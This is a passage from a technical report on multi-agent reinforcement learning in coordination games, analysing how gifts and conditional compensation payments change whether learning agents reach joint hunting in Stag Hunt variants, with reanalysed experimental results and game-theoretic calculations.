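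With starting scores of 1 and 0, for example, the coordinates are 0.37 and 1. By the time the first has fallen to 0.01, the second has fallen only to 0.64, and the odds of Hunt over Forage have risen from less than 3:1 to 64:1. As the process continues, the leading action takes almost all of the probability before the ordinary payoffs have much effect.

If both agents start with Hunt ahead of Forage among the actions without gifts, a large enough gift therefore leads them to joint hunting, however negative r is. If both start with Forage ahead, it leads them to joint foraging. If each agent is equally likely to start either way, independently of the other, at least a quarter of starting points lead to joint hunting. When the agents start with different actions ahead, one becomes nearly certain to hunt and the other nearly certain to forage, and the ordinary payoffs then determine which action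 they settle on. In the medium-risk game, the hunter could gain 7 by switching and the forager only 1, which favours joint foraging unless the hunter is much more certain than the forager and so slower to change.

Without gifts, agents in the medium-risk game need to hunt 87.5% of the time before hunting reinforces itself. With a very large gift, they in effect need to hunt only slightly more often than they forage. The gift can therefore enlarge the basin of attraction for joint hunting without making hunting any safer.

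*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) describes a similar advantage for the early leader when a single agent learns alone. In its example, the agent starts out taking the worst of three actions 94% of the time. The probability of the best action rises from the start if the agent initially takes it 5% of the time and the second-best 1%, but falls at first if those figures are swapped. The worst action lowers the agent's average reward, as the gifting actions do in the Stag Hunt, and the more common of the two better actions gains more from that.

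### Where gifts can do harm

Strengthening whichever action the agents currently take more often helps only if that is the action one wants, or if the ordinary incentives would otherwise have pushed the agents the wrong way. In Assurance, the ordinary incentives mostly push the right way already, because they favour the first action, the better one to match on, whenever the agents take it more than a third of the time. Two agents who each take it 40% of the time are leaning towards the worse action, but without gifts they still learn the better one.

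For example, suppose two identical agents each score the first action 0.4 below the second. Without gifts, each takes the first action 40.1% of the time. The expected advantage of that action is 3 × 0.401 − 1 = 0.20, and its log-odds rise at a rate of about 0.10. Both agents are above the threshold and go on to reach the better equilibrium.

Now add gifts of 10. The first action without a gift has a score 0.4 below the other three, so each agent takes it 18.3% of the time and takes each of the others 27.2% of the time. Counting both versions, the agent takes the first action 45.5% of the time, which is further above the threshold than before. It also gives in 54.5% of rounds. The ordinary incentive now contributes +0.08 to the rate, and the cost of giving contributes

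10 × 0.545 × (0.183 − 0.272) = −0.49.

The log-odds of choosing the first action without a gift over the second without a gift therefore fall at a rate of about 0.41. If we count each action both with and without a gift, the log-odds fall at a rate of 0.37.

Following the same path in small steps confirms that the damage is lasting. The total probability of the first action drops below a third in less than one unit of time. From then on, the ordinary incentive and the cost of giving both favour the second action, and the agents settle on the worse equilibrium, though they would have coordinated well without the option to give.

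Whether a large gift helps or hurts depends on where the threshold lies. In the three Stag Hunts it is above one half, so some pairs lean towards hunting but not strongly enough to succeed without gifts, and a large gift can help them succeed. In Assurance it is below one half, so some pairs that lean towards the worse action would still succeed without gifts, and a large gift can cause them to settle on the worse action instead.

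The calculation suggests that unconditional gifts can hurt where the good equilibrium already has the larger basin. However, it uses only one start in each game, which isn't enough to measure a basin. The gift of 10 is also five times the best payoff in Assurance, so smaller gifts should do less damage.

### How far this depends on the learning rule

The whole effect depends on the factor π_j, which some closely related learners lack. In Hedge, the exponential version of the running-total learners covered earlier, each action's score changes at the rate U_j, however often the agent takes that action. The difference between the scores for Hunt without a gift and Forage without a gift then changes at rate d alone, because what the agent gives away cancels, just as the gifts it receives do. In the medium-risk example, the score for Hunt would fall relative to the score for Forage at a rate of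 1.80 from the first step, and the pair would end up foraging.

Hedge in continuous time follows the replicator equation, a standard model of evolution in which strategies spread according to how far they beat the average. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* points out that a softmax policy follows the same equation if it learns by the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the scores. So two agents could have the same policy, the same payoffs and the same option to give, and gifts would change where learning ends only for the one that follows the ordinary gradient.

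Hennes and colleagues show the same contrast by adding a useless action to matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they don't. They fix the opponent to show heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, and measure the learner's regret, which is how much less it earns than the best single action would have earned. As games get longer, the softmax learner's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. When they add an action that always forfeits the round, its regret grows much faster, in proportion to the number of rounds. Hedge's regret stays constant with or without the forfeit. Players have no reason to choose either forfeiting or giving, but adding either option changes how softmax learners use their other actions.

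Adding a bad option can also change the outcome for players who do choose their best replies. Kim and Wong (2010), in *Long-run equilibria with dominated strategies*, prove that adding one suitable strictly dominated action can make any strict equilibrium of a symmetric game the long-run outcome. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Long-run equilibria, dominated strategies, and local interactions*, sets out their example. Two players who both take A get 8 each, and two who both take B get 6 each. If one takes A and the other takes B, the first gets 0 and the second gets 4. B is risk-dominant, since A is worth taking only if at least three fifths of the others take it. The added action C is terrible for anyone who takes it, and an opponent who meets it loses W after taking A or 2W after taking B. If 1% of the population takes C by mistake and everyone else takes B, A is the better reply if W exceeds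 594.

This works because C changes how the other players rank A and B, which an unconditional gift can't do.

The result depends on who meets whom, even with Kim and Wong's stronger kind of action. Weidenholzer places the players around a circle, where each meets only its nearest neighbours. If each meets one neighbour on either side and there are more than eight players, the players still settle on the risk-dominant action in the long run, whatever dominated actions are added. A few neighbours taking the risk-dominant action are enough to start it spreading, while mistakes that undermine it have only local effects.

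Real learners usually estimate the gradient from the rewards they happen to receive, so gifts cancel only on average. In any one round, a gift of 10 makes whatever the agent just did look better, and a simple learner will do more of it, whether it was hunting or foraging. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, study this effect through the baseline, the amount a learner subtracts from each reward before updating. Lowering the baseline has the same effect as adding a constant bonus. They show that a lower baseline makes a learner "committal", meaning that it settles quickly on the actions it has been taking, good or bad.

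In the simplest test by Chung and colleagues, one action always pays 1 and another always pays 0, and a baseline of −1 has the effect of adding 1 to every reward. With three different step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of 100 runs got stuck on the action that pays nothing. Those runs used the natural gradient. Chung and colleagues prove a more favourable result for the ordinary gradient, but they see committal behaviour there too. A learner can avoid much of the problem by subtracting its own average reward, which removes the predictable part of the gifts. If it doesn't, early gifts could reinforce whatever the agents already tend to do, which in a risky Stag Hunt is often foraging.

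A DQN agent has no softmax and no factor π_j. It compares its estimates for the four actions directly, and on average the gifts it receives and the reward it gives away don't change the difference between hunting and foraging. If gifts change what DQN agents learn, they more likely do so through chance variation in the rewards and errors in the network's estimates, and the gradient model can't predict which outcome those would favour.

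## What the training experiments found

The gradient model can't predict how gifts affect DQN agents, so researchers have to train agents to find out. Wang and colleagues did this in nine games. A year earlier, Lupu and Precup had tested three gifting rules on ten agents that collect apples from a shared supply.

### Nine games, with and without gifts

Wang and colleagues gave every agent its own DQN. They trained the agents 1,024 times without gifts and 1,024 times with gifts of 10, each time from a random initialisation, and counted the runs that ended at the prosocial equilibrium. Exploration fell from 30% to 1%. There is nothing to observe in the one-shot games, so the network's input is always zero and it only has to learn one number for each of the two actions without gifts or the four with them. Each agent can store 100,000 past rounds, so early experiences stay in its training data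 for a long time.

Three of the games are variants of the medium-risk Stag Hunt. Two of them have three and four players, and each agent picks one action, plays it against every other agent and receives the average payoff. In the third, two agents play ten rounds, and each sees the other's latest action.

| Game | Without gifts | With gifts | Change in points (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach or Stravinsky | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0 |
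| Pure Coordination | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0 |
| Assurance | 56.8% | 63.3% | +6.5 (±4.2) |
| Stag Hunt, low risk | 25.4% | 22.0% | −3.4 (±3.7) |
| Stag Hunt, medium risk | 8.6% | 21.4% | +12.8 (±3.0) |
| Stag Hunt, high risk | 0.0% | 19.0% | +19.0 (±2.4) |
| Three players | 7.8% | 12.1% | +4.3 (±2.6) |
| Four players | 5.1% | 7.4% | +2.3 (±2.1) |
| Ten rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% | +19.7 (±2.4) |

The margins are new calculations for this report. A success rate p measured over 1,024 independent runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/1024), which is 1.3 points for a rate of 21.4%. The standard error of a difference between two rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error of the difference.

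The gains in the medium-risk, high-risk and ten-round games are far too large to be due to chance. The gains in Assurance and with three players are about three standard errors, which is still convincing with seven differences tested. The four-player gain is only 2.2 standard errors, so with that many tests it could easily be due to chance. The low-risk loss could also be due to chance, which would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. Wang and colleagues also saw a slight loss at low risk when they varied the gift value, which makes a small real effect somewhat more likely.

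These margins cover only the variation due to random starts. All the runs come from one paper and use one learning rate and one exploration schedule. A different schedule could easily shift the results by more than the margins, so an independent repetition with other settings would be more informative than another thousand runs with the same ones.

Most runs fail even where gifts clearly help. In the medium-risk game, the percentages correspond to 88 successful runs without gifts and 219 with them, so 805 runs with gifts still failed. If the failed runs end in joint foraging, gifts raise the average final reward per agent from 1.09 to 1.21, while joint hunting would give each agent 2.

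### Why about one run in five succeeds

Without gifts, the success rate in the two-player Stag Hunt falls from 25.4% to 8.6% to zero as risk rises. With gifts, it is 22.0%, 21.4% and 19.0%, differences small enough to be due to chance. So gifts seem to make the outcome almost independent of how bad it is to hunt alone.

The results without gifts fit the earlier calculation about exploration. A randomly initialised network is as likely to favour hunting as foraging, so both agents start out favouring hunting in about a quarter of runs. In the low-risk game, a partner who favours hunting but explores 30% of the time is still worth hunting with, so these pairs should keep hunting. Pairs that start with different preferences should mostly end up foraging, because the lone hunter has more to gain by switching. This predicts a success rate of about 25%, and the observed rate is 25.4%.

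At higher risk, hunting with a willing partner is worthwhile only once exploration falls below the limits worked out earlier, 1/4 at medium risk and 1/6 at high risk. If exploration shrinks by the same proportion at every step and reaches 1% at step 20,000, it falls below these limits after about 1,100 steps at medium risk and 3,500 at high risk. Two willing hunters have to keep hunting until then, even though they would earn higher rewards by stopping. At medium risk, the success rate of 8.6% means that about a third of willing pairs manage this. No willing pairs manage it at high risk.

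Suppose that large gifts obscure the ordinary payoffs early in training, so that each agent keeps to the action it happened to favour until exploration has faded. Both agents would then hunt in a quarter of runs at every level of risk. Three agents would all hunt in an eighth of runs, and four in a sixteenth. Smaller groups of hunters wouldn't last, because a hunter in the medium-risk game with two neighbours hunting and one foraging gets (2 + 2 − 6)/3 = −0.67 on average, less than the 1 it would get from foraging.

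| Players | Success if each agent keeps its initial preference | Actual success with gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 25% | 19.0% to 22.0% |
| Three | 12.5% | 12.1% |
| Four | 6.3% | 7.4% |

The three- and four-player results match this explanation within their margins, and the two-player results are a little low. The explanation would also show why gifts add so little in larger groups. Wang and colleagues point out that coordination gets harder as the number of agents grows, but if the explanation is right, the groups without gifts were already close to the most that gifts could achieve. The explanation was constructed after the results were known, so the close match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

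### What the gifts might be doing

Wang and colleagues are partly right to say that gifts make hunting less risky, but gifts don't change which action has the higher average payoff. A willing hunter who gives only when it explores gives in half of the rounds in which it forages and about 9% of the rounds in which it hunts. Its partner therefore tends to receive gifts when hunting goes wrong, and in the medium-risk game they raise the average payoff for hunting alone from −6 to −1. But, as explained earlier, gifts add just as much to the payoff for foraging.

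They also find that riskier games need larger gifts, roughly in proportion to the risk, and take this as support for their explanation. But the same pattern would appear if gifts work by drowning out the ordinary payoffs, because larger ordinary losses would then require larger gifts.

They suggest that the low-risk loss occurs because the extra actions make exploration harder and uncertainty about the partner favours foraging. An agent with four actions does have twice as many values to estimate, but an exploring partner still hunts in half of its random rounds, so it is no less reliable than before. This explanation also can't account for the gains at higher risk, where the agents have the same extra actions.

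Noise from the gifts is a more plausible explanation. In the medium-risk game at 30% exploration, foraging earns only 0.2 more per round than hunting with a willing partner. To measure that difference to within half its size, a learner that averaged its rewards would need to try each action about 820 times without gifts, or about 2,500 times if its partner gave only when exploring. The extra noise could keep a pair hunting long enough for exploration to fade and hunting to become the better choice.

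At high risk, though, the same calculation gives only about 115 tries without gifts and 195 with them, far fewer than the 3,500 steps that a pair would have to last. Accidental gifts are therefore not enough to explain the 19% success rate. Deliberate gifts at the start might have a larger effect. A randomly initialised agent has a one-in-two chance of preferring a giving action. If it does, its partner gets an extra 10 in most rounds until the agent learns not to give. The partner credits the extra reward to whatever it was doing, and those rounds stay in its memory. A partner that happened to be hunting would then overrate hunting for a long time. This fits the pattern in the results, but nobody has shown that it happens in these runs.

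The gradient calculation suggested that large gifts could do harm in Assurance, but the DQN agents' success there rose by 6.5 points, so the harm didn't carry over to them. This doesn't refute the calculation, which applies only to softmax agents. Wang and colleagues mapped basins only for the Stag Hunt, so their results don't settle what gifts do to softmax agents in Assurance.

The DQN agents also had plenty of room to improve in Assurance. Without gifts, they reached the better equilibrium 56.8% of the time, while the simple gradient model used for the Stag Hunt would reach it from 78% of uniformly random starts. If each agent kept its initial preference, and the ordinary payoffs determined the outcome for pairs that started with different preferences, success could range from 25% to 75%. Both actual results lie in that range, so the Assurance results can't confirm this account either.

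An equilibrium with gifts can't explain the rise from zero to 19.7% in the ten-round game, because ten rounds are too few for any threat to sustain a gift of 10, as shown earlier. Something that happens during learning is again the more likely cause. Wang and colleagues also say that repetition makes coordination harder both with and without gifts. The fall from 8.6% to zero without gifts is clear, but the difference between 21.4% and 19.7% with gifts is within sampling error.

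In one plotted run, both agents were set to favour giving at the start. The gifts died out, and the agents ended up hunting together. This illustrates that gifts are temporary, but a single successful run can't show that the gifts caused the success.

Three further experiments would separate the explanations:

- Charge the giver but destroy the gift. If success rises as much as before, the recipient's gain is irrelevant.
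- Pay agents 10 at random moments, with no giver. If that works too, the noise is enough.
- Give each agent two extra actions that merely duplicate hunting and foraging. This would measure the effect of a larger action space by itself.

### Gifts among apple-pickers

Lupu and Precup had already run an experiment similar to the first of these, but in a very different game called Harvest. Ten agents move around a grid and get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. Apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare for the rest of the episode. Agents can also tag each other with a beam, which removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. Tagging brings no direct reward, but it leaves fewer competitors for the apples.

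Without gifts, agents first learn to gather so quickly that they strip the patches. Returns collapse between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500, then recover once the agents learn to tag each other often enough to keep the number of active gatherers down to what the apples can support.

Lupu and Precup added a second beam, with the same range, that splits a gift of 1 equally among the agents it reaches. They compared the three rules described earlier: zero-sum gifts, a fixed budget (40 per episode here) and a replenished budget (which grows by 1 for every two apples collected). Under both budget rules, the collapse was as deep and as long as without gifts. Under the zero-sum rule, performance dipped only slightly, and the agents reached their best performance at around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

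Lupu and Precup favour an explanation based on accidental gifts rather than generosity. The agents started by choosing every action at random, so they often fired the gift beam by accident. Under the zero-sum rule, an accidental gift reduces the giver's reward by 1, but only if another agent is in range. An agent can avoid this loss by tagging the agents in front of it, which removes them from range. The agents therefore had a reason to practise tagging long before they needed it to protect the apples, and they had already learned to aim when returns began to fall.

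The firing rates support this. During most of the period when the other groups collapsed, the zero-sum agents fired about a quarter as often as agents without gifts but kept more of their competitors out of the game, so they must have been hitting more often.

The gifts helped mainly through a side effect. Agents weren't rewarding each other for leaving apples on the tree, and they couldn't have singled out a considerate neighbour, because they all looked alike. Under the budget rules, gifts also raise the recipient's reward but take nothing from the giver's. If receiving gifts had prevented the collapse, those rules should have helped too. The comparison isn't perfect, because agents with budgets could give only a limited amount. But it suggests that the giver's loss was what mattered, as in the gradient model, where destroying the gifts would make no difference. A small penalty for firing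 the gift beam at someone might have taught the agents the same skill.

Lupu and Precup think that gifts also made the agents less greedy. They took agents saved at different points in training, disabled both beams and let them gather apples without retraining. All the groups eventually became greedy, but between episodes 1,500 and 3,000 the zero-sum agents sometimes left isolated apples alone. Gifting levelled off in the same period, and the researchers believe that agents were using gifts to encourage restraint. They may be right, but these agents had also trained with fewer active competitors, and the test can't rule out that this alone made waiting for apples to regrow more worthwhile.

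Agents stopped giving here as well as they learnt. Early in training, some zero-sum agents had negative returns because they gave away more than they gathered. Agents with budgets still used the gift action occasionally, but only as a way of doing nothing once their budget had run out. DQN agents can't predict how a gift will change what others learn, though other methods train agents to do this.

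The Harvest result is less precise than those for the coordination games. Each curve averages four sets of training settings, with ten test episodes for each, and the shaded bands show the highest and lowest values instead of a standard error. Harvest also differs from a Stag Hunt because, without tagging, an agent that held back would lose apples to the rest, so restraint isn't an equilibrium. All four groups ended up with about the same number of active agents and the same equality of returns, so zero-sum gifts got the agents through a bad period but didn't give them a better final outcome.

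### Could a better learning rule do without gifts?

If DQN is bad at reaching joint hunting, replacing it might be simpler than adding gifts. Several recent papers report learners that reach joint hunting unaided, but they use different payoffs, which matter at least as much as the learning rule.

In the Stag Hunt in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, three methods reached joint hunting in all 30 runs: the paper's own evolutionary method, the same method without its main innovation, and a deep policy gradient. The innovation therefore can't be the reason for the success. The paper suggests that this game may have suited the policy gradient, which failed to coordinate reliably in a version of Bach or Stravinsky. Fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the other's past behaviour, reached joint hunting in only about 47% of runs, and a method that builds a growing pool of strategies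 did so in 23%.

The paper calls its game high-risk, but the hunting threshold is only 1/2, so the exploration trap does not arise. Hunting with a willing hunter is worthwhile no matter how much that hunter explores.

However, two Q-learners may fail to learn to hunt together even when the threshold is fairly easy. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, trained two ordinary Q-learners on another Stag Hunt with a threshold of 1/2. Exploration fell from 30% to 1%, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments. In the one-shot game, the pair settled on hare. When the learners could remember the last two rounds, they ended up choosing each action about half the time. The same kind of learner did learn to hunt with a partner who knew the payoffs and always hunted.

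Chasparis provides the strongest case for changing the learning rule. His agents are independent and self-interested, and they see only their own rewards. In the standard version of the rule, an agent becomes more likely to repeat its last action, in proportion to the reward. Chasparis adds an aspiration level, a slow-moving average of the agent's past rewards, and the agent reinforces an action much less if the reward falls below this level.

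His example pays each agent 5 for hunting together, 4 for foraging together, 1 for hunting alone and 3 for foraging while the partner hunts, which gives a threshold of 3/5. Suppose two agents are used to foraging together and have an aspiration level of 4. If both happen to hunt, each gets 5, which exceeds that level, so each reinforces hunting at full strength. With the step size in his simulation, one such round raises an agent's probability of hunting from near zero to about 30%. If the agents are instead used to hunting, with an aspiration level of 5, and both happen to forage, each gets 4. The formula then gives 4 + 10 × (4 − 5) = −6, which the rule replaces with a minimum of 0.04, so foraging gains almost nothing. A chance round of hunting together can therefore move the pair from foraging to hunting, but a chance round of foraging together has very little effect on a pair used to hunting.

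In the simulation, agents with the standard rule spent most of their time foraging together, while agents with aspirations spent most of theirs hunting together. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata* (2018) reports that under this kind of aspiration rule, joint hunting is the only stochastically stable outcome, meaning the only one where agents still spend a share of their time as random mistakes become extremely rare. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (Chasparis, 2025) extends the theory to a wider class of games and to noisy rewards, and derives conditions under which agents reach efficient equilibria. These results describe long-run behavior, so they don't show how often a training run of fixed length would succeed.

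*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) does not have agents learn independently. Its method solves for a joint equilibrium at each step, using every agent's estimated payoffs. In a Stag Hunt played on a nine-by-nine grid, less risk-averse agents learnt to hunt stag and earned a team return of nearly 60, while more risk-averse agents settled on hare and earned about 20. But when the researchers made a partner behave erratically after training, the stag hunters lost much more of their return than the hare hunters did, so the benefit of learning to hunt stag depends partly on the partner remaining reliable.

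| Experiment | Hunt together | Hunt alone | Forage, partner hunts | Forage together | Threshold | Result without gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Governing Strategic Dynamics* | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1/2 | Three methods hunt in every run |
| Waldner and colleagues | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | Two Q-learners forage |
| Gonzales and colleagues | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | Depends on risk aversion |
| Chasparis | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3/5 | Mostly hunt, with aspirations |
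| Wang and colleagues, low risk | 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 25.4% of runs hunt |
| Wang and colleagues, medium risk | 2 | −6 | 1 | 1 | 7/8 | 8.6% of runs hunt |
| Wang and colleagues, high risk | 2 | −10 | 1 | 1 | 11/12 | 0.0% of runs hunt |

All the successes without gifts come from games with a lower threshold than the low-risk game, where gifts already don't help DQN. They show that some learners don't need gifts in mild games, but not that, in games where gifts help, these learners would outperform DQN learners that can give them.

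Chasparis's rule would be the natural one to try there. It requires positive payoffs, but adding 7 to every payoff in the medium-risk game would make them positive without changing the threshold. The payoffs would then be 9 for joint hunting, 1 for hunting alone and 8 for foraging. With the settings from his simulation, two agents used to foraging would still reinforce an accidental joint hunt at full strength, and two agents used to hunting would still barely reinforce an accidental return to foraging. However, the first accidental joint hunt could take a long time to happen. His agents act at random 4% of the time, so two committed foragers would both hunt in only about one round in 2,500.

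## Payments that depend on what the recipient does

An unconditional gift can't change which action its recipient prefers. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states the general rule that adding an amount that depends only on what the other players do leaves a player's incentives unchanged. A conditional payment is still a zero-sum transfer, but it can change which action the recipient prefers. The payer promises it in advance and owes it only if the players take stated actions, so the recipient can earn it by choosing one action over another.

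### A bonus and a compensation promise

In the medium-risk Stag Hunt, r is −6. If the payer forages, the other player gets −6 from hunting and 1 from foraging, so only a payment for hunting above 7 makes hunting the better choice.

Suppose the payer promises a bonus of 8 whenever the partner hunts. The payoffs become these, with the payer's first:

| Bonus of 8 | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
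|---|---|---|
| **Payer hunts** | −6, 10 | −6, 1 |
| **Payer forages** | −7, 2 | 1, 1 |

The partner now hunts regardless of what the payer does. The payer's best reply is to hunt too, but it owes 8 every round and nets −6, 7 less than if both foraged. It could withdraw the bonus once both players hunt reliably, since joint hunting is stable without it. Even then, it would need seven rounds of joint hunting without the bonus to make up for each round in which it paid.

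The payer gains only 1 when the pair moves from foraging to hunting, so a permanent bonus would have to be smaller than 1. With a bonus b, the partner's hunting threshold is (7 − b)/8. Even a bonus of 1 lowers it only from 7/8 to 3/4, and joint foraging remains an equilibrium.

Now suppose the payer promises 8 as compensation, which it owes only if the partner hunts while the payer forages:

| Compensation of 8 | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
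|---|---|---|
| **Payer hunts** | 2, 2 | −6, 1 |
| **Payer forages** | −7, 2 | 1, 1 |

Only the top-left cell differs from the previous table. The partner gets 2 from hunting and 1 from foraging, whatever the payer does, so hunting is strictly dominant for the partner. When the partner hunts, the payer gets 2 from hunting and −7 from foraging, so the payer hunts too and owes nothing. Joint hunting is now the only equilibrium.

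The promise also changes the payer's incentives. If the partner hunts with probability q, the payer expects 8q − 6 from hunting and 1 − 8q from foraging, so its threshold for hunting falls from 7/8 to 7/16. Under the bonus, the threshold stays at 7/8 because the payer owes the bonus whichever action it takes. If both players promise compensation of 8, hunting is strictly dominant for both.

In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) use the same device in a game with the payoffs of Assurance. The row player promises to pay 2 if it takes the worse action while the column player takes the better one. The only equilibrium is then for both players to take the better action.

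### What the promise costs while the agents learn

Players who understand the promise never trigger the payment, but independent learners do because they learn what the promise is worth only by paying or receiving the money.

If two DQN agents already favour hunting but still explore 30% of the time, the payer forages by accident in 15% of rounds and the partner hunts in 85%. The payer therefore owes compensation in about 13% of rounds and pays an average of 1.02 per round. When exploration has fallen to 1%, the average is 0.04 per round. Over the 20,000 steps of Wang and colleagues' exploration schedule, the payer would pay about 6,300 in total, or 0.31 per round.

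At first, with 30% exploration, the payer's average reward is −0.19, compared with 0.13 for each agent in a pair that favours foraging and explores at the same rate. The payer starts to earn a higher average reward than the foragers once exploration falls below about 22%, roughly 1,800 steps into the schedule. By the end it averages 1.92, compared with 0.97 for the foragers.

The promise also removes the exploration trap for a payer with a willing partner. At 30% exploration, the payer still gets 0.8 from hunting, but foraging now yields −5.8 instead of 1. The partner gets exactly 2 from hunting in every round, so it doesn't have to average over varying rewards.

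The difficult case is when the payer still favours foraging after the partner has learnt to hunt. At 30% exploration, the payer owes compensation in 72% of rounds, or 5.8 per round on average. These payments are expensive, but they also give the payer a strong reason to switch to hunting.

Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) prove a result that covers this sequence in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*. If one player has a strictly dominant action, the next has a strict best reply once the first takes it, and so on through the group, then no-regret learners all converge to the resulting equilibrium. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret shrinks to zero. The theorem does not guarantee success for DQN agents, which may not meet that condition.

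### Observation, enforcement and means to pay

Someone must see both players' actions to know when compensation is due, but only the recipient's to know when the bonus is due. Someone must also enforce the payment, since a payer who has just foraged would rather keep its money. Jackson and Wilkie assume that promises are public and binding, and suggest that reputation, a court, or a bond held by a third party could enforce them.

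Learners don't need to understand or believe a promise of payment, as long as the payment always arrives. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, the agents never see the payment rule. A training environment could therefore enforce compensation by automatically moving reward from one agent to the other.

The payer also needs reserves, because it earns only 1 in a round where it owes 8. If it can pay only from that round's earnings, a partner who hunts alone gets −5 instead of −6, and the partner's threshold falls only from 87.5% to 85.7%. A deposit of 8 would cover one mismatch, but an exploring agent would need to replenish it repeatedly.

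### Larger groups

In Wang and colleagues' three-player Stag Hunt, a hunter gets 2 if both other players hunt, −2 if only one does and −6 if neither does. It is no longer enough for one player to promise compensation if it forages, because the third player might forage instead.

Suppose that each promise is worth 4 and falls due when the recipient hunts while the promiser forages. Call the players A, B and C:

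- B and C both promise to compensate A. A then gets 2 from hunting whatever they do, since one forager leaves it with −2 + 4 and two leave it with −6 + 8.
- C also promises to compensate B. With A certain to hunt, B gets 2 from hunting whether C hunts or pays.
- C needs no promise, because both others hunt.

Everyone hunts and nobody owes a payment. The same number of promises can fail if they form a circle, with A promising to pay B, B promising to pay C and C promising to pay A. If everyone is foraging, a player who switches to hunting receives only one payment and ends up with −2, so joint foraging is still an equilibrium.

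*Optimal Collaterals in Multi-Enterprise Investment Networks* (Babaioff, Kolumbus and Winter, 2020) studies a similar problem in finance. Each investor either puts a fixed sum into a firm or keeps it, and the firm fails if it can't raise enough to cover its costs. To attract investors, the firm promises collateral that they can claim only if they lose money. Whenever collateral can make full investment the only equilibrium, one of the cheapest schemes does so through a chain of decisions like the one above. Finding the cheapest scheme is computationally hard even for a single firm.

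The problem is harder when firms also invest in one another, because a firm that fails can't make its own investments, even if it has an incentive to. If the investment links contain no loops, each firm can design its collateral as if the other firms didn't exist. With a loop, the total collateral required can be arbitrarily higher, and in some networks no amount is enough.

Compensation also works when everyone's benefit depends on the lowest effort in the group. Suppose each player chooses an effort from 1 to 7 at a cost of 1 per unit, and everyone receives 2 for each unit of the lowest effort. If all choose the same effort, each player's payoff equals that effort. Every common level is an equilibrium because a player who raises their effort alone adds cost without raising the lowest effort, while one who lowers it by a unit saves 1 but loses 2. Everyone does best when all choose 7, but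 a player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 gets −5.

Suppose the player with the lowest effort owes every other player 1.5 for each unit of effort above that level, and players who tie for lowest split the payment. An extra unit above the minimum now costs 1 and brings in 1.5. A player with the lowest effort also gains by raising it, partly because it then owes less. Choosing 7 is therefore strictly dominant for everyone, and nobody pays at the equilibrium. But in a group of ten, a player who chooses 1 while the others choose 7 owes 81, although nobody can earn more than 7 from the game itself.

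### When an outsider pays

An outsider can make such promises with its own money. Monderer and Tennenholtz call this k-implementation, where k is the most that the outsider has to pay when players avoid dominated actions. For a target combination of actions z in a finite game, the lowest possible cost is

k(z) = Σ_i max over x_i of [u_i(x_i, z_{−i}) − u_i(z)],

where z_{−i} is what the other players do in z. Each term is the most that one player could gain by deviating alone, so the cost is zero at any equilibrium. As well as joint hunting by two players, an outsider can therefore secure joint hunting by three players, or an effort of 7 in the least-effort game, for nothing.

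Free promises can also settle a conflict over which equilibrium to choose. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's example, two agents each pick a fast or a slow service, and sharing a service halves its value. Each agent wants the fast one to itself. The outsider promises 10 to agent 1 if both pick the fast service and 10 to agent 2 if both pick the slow one. With these promises, agent 1 prefers fast and agent 2 prefers slow whatever the other does, so they never share a service and the outsider never has to pay.

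Learners make mistakes before they settle, so the outsider has to spend something. In the scheme Zhang and colleagues use to steer no-regret learners, a player who follows the target gets compensation if another player doesn't, plus a small bonus α in every round. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, compensation of 1 makes the target action at least as good as any other, and the bonus makes it strictly better.

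A larger α moves the players to the target faster but costs more once they are there. Zhang and colleagues set α in proportion to the square root of the average regret. If total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds T, average payments shrink at least as fast as T^(−1/4), so halving this bound takes 16 times as many rounds.

Payoffs in the medium-risk Stag Hunt range from −6 to 2, so compensation of 1 on the normalized scale is worth 8. With that compensation, hunting yields 1 more than foraging even without the bonus, so the outsider can drop the bonus. By the same argument, the bound on average payments then shrinks as T^(−1/2), so a run only four times as long halves it. If regret is at most √T, the bound after a million rounds is under 2% of the payoff range without the bonus and 18% with it.

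No fixed budget can steer every no-regret learner, but some need only a finite amount. The impossibility proof uses players who return to the worse equilibrium whenever the current payments allow it, and otherwise collect money until the budget runs out. Two Hedge learners don't behave this way. If both start by hunting half the time and the outsider pays 8 for hunting alone, the probability p of hunting rises at the rate p(1 − p), which is also the probability that a given player hunts alone. The total paid to each player is therefore 8 times the rise in p. Since p rises from 0.5 to 1, this is 8 × 0.5 = 4 in the units of time used earlier, or about 400 per player with a learning step of 0.01 per round.

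So far the outsider has known the payoffs, but *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* shows how it can learn them. The outsider adjusts its payments to keep an agent's total reward as low as possible, while the agent learns to raise it. On average, the payments come to offset the differences in payoff between the agent's actions, so the outsider can infer those differences from the payments. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, combine this kind of learning with steering in games with several moves, where the outsider sees only what happened in each round. Their bound on average payments shrinks at about T^(−1/8), where T is the number of rounds, so halving the bound requires roughly 256 times as many rounds. They also assume that the outsider can sort rounds into labelled contexts and that the agents learn separately in each.

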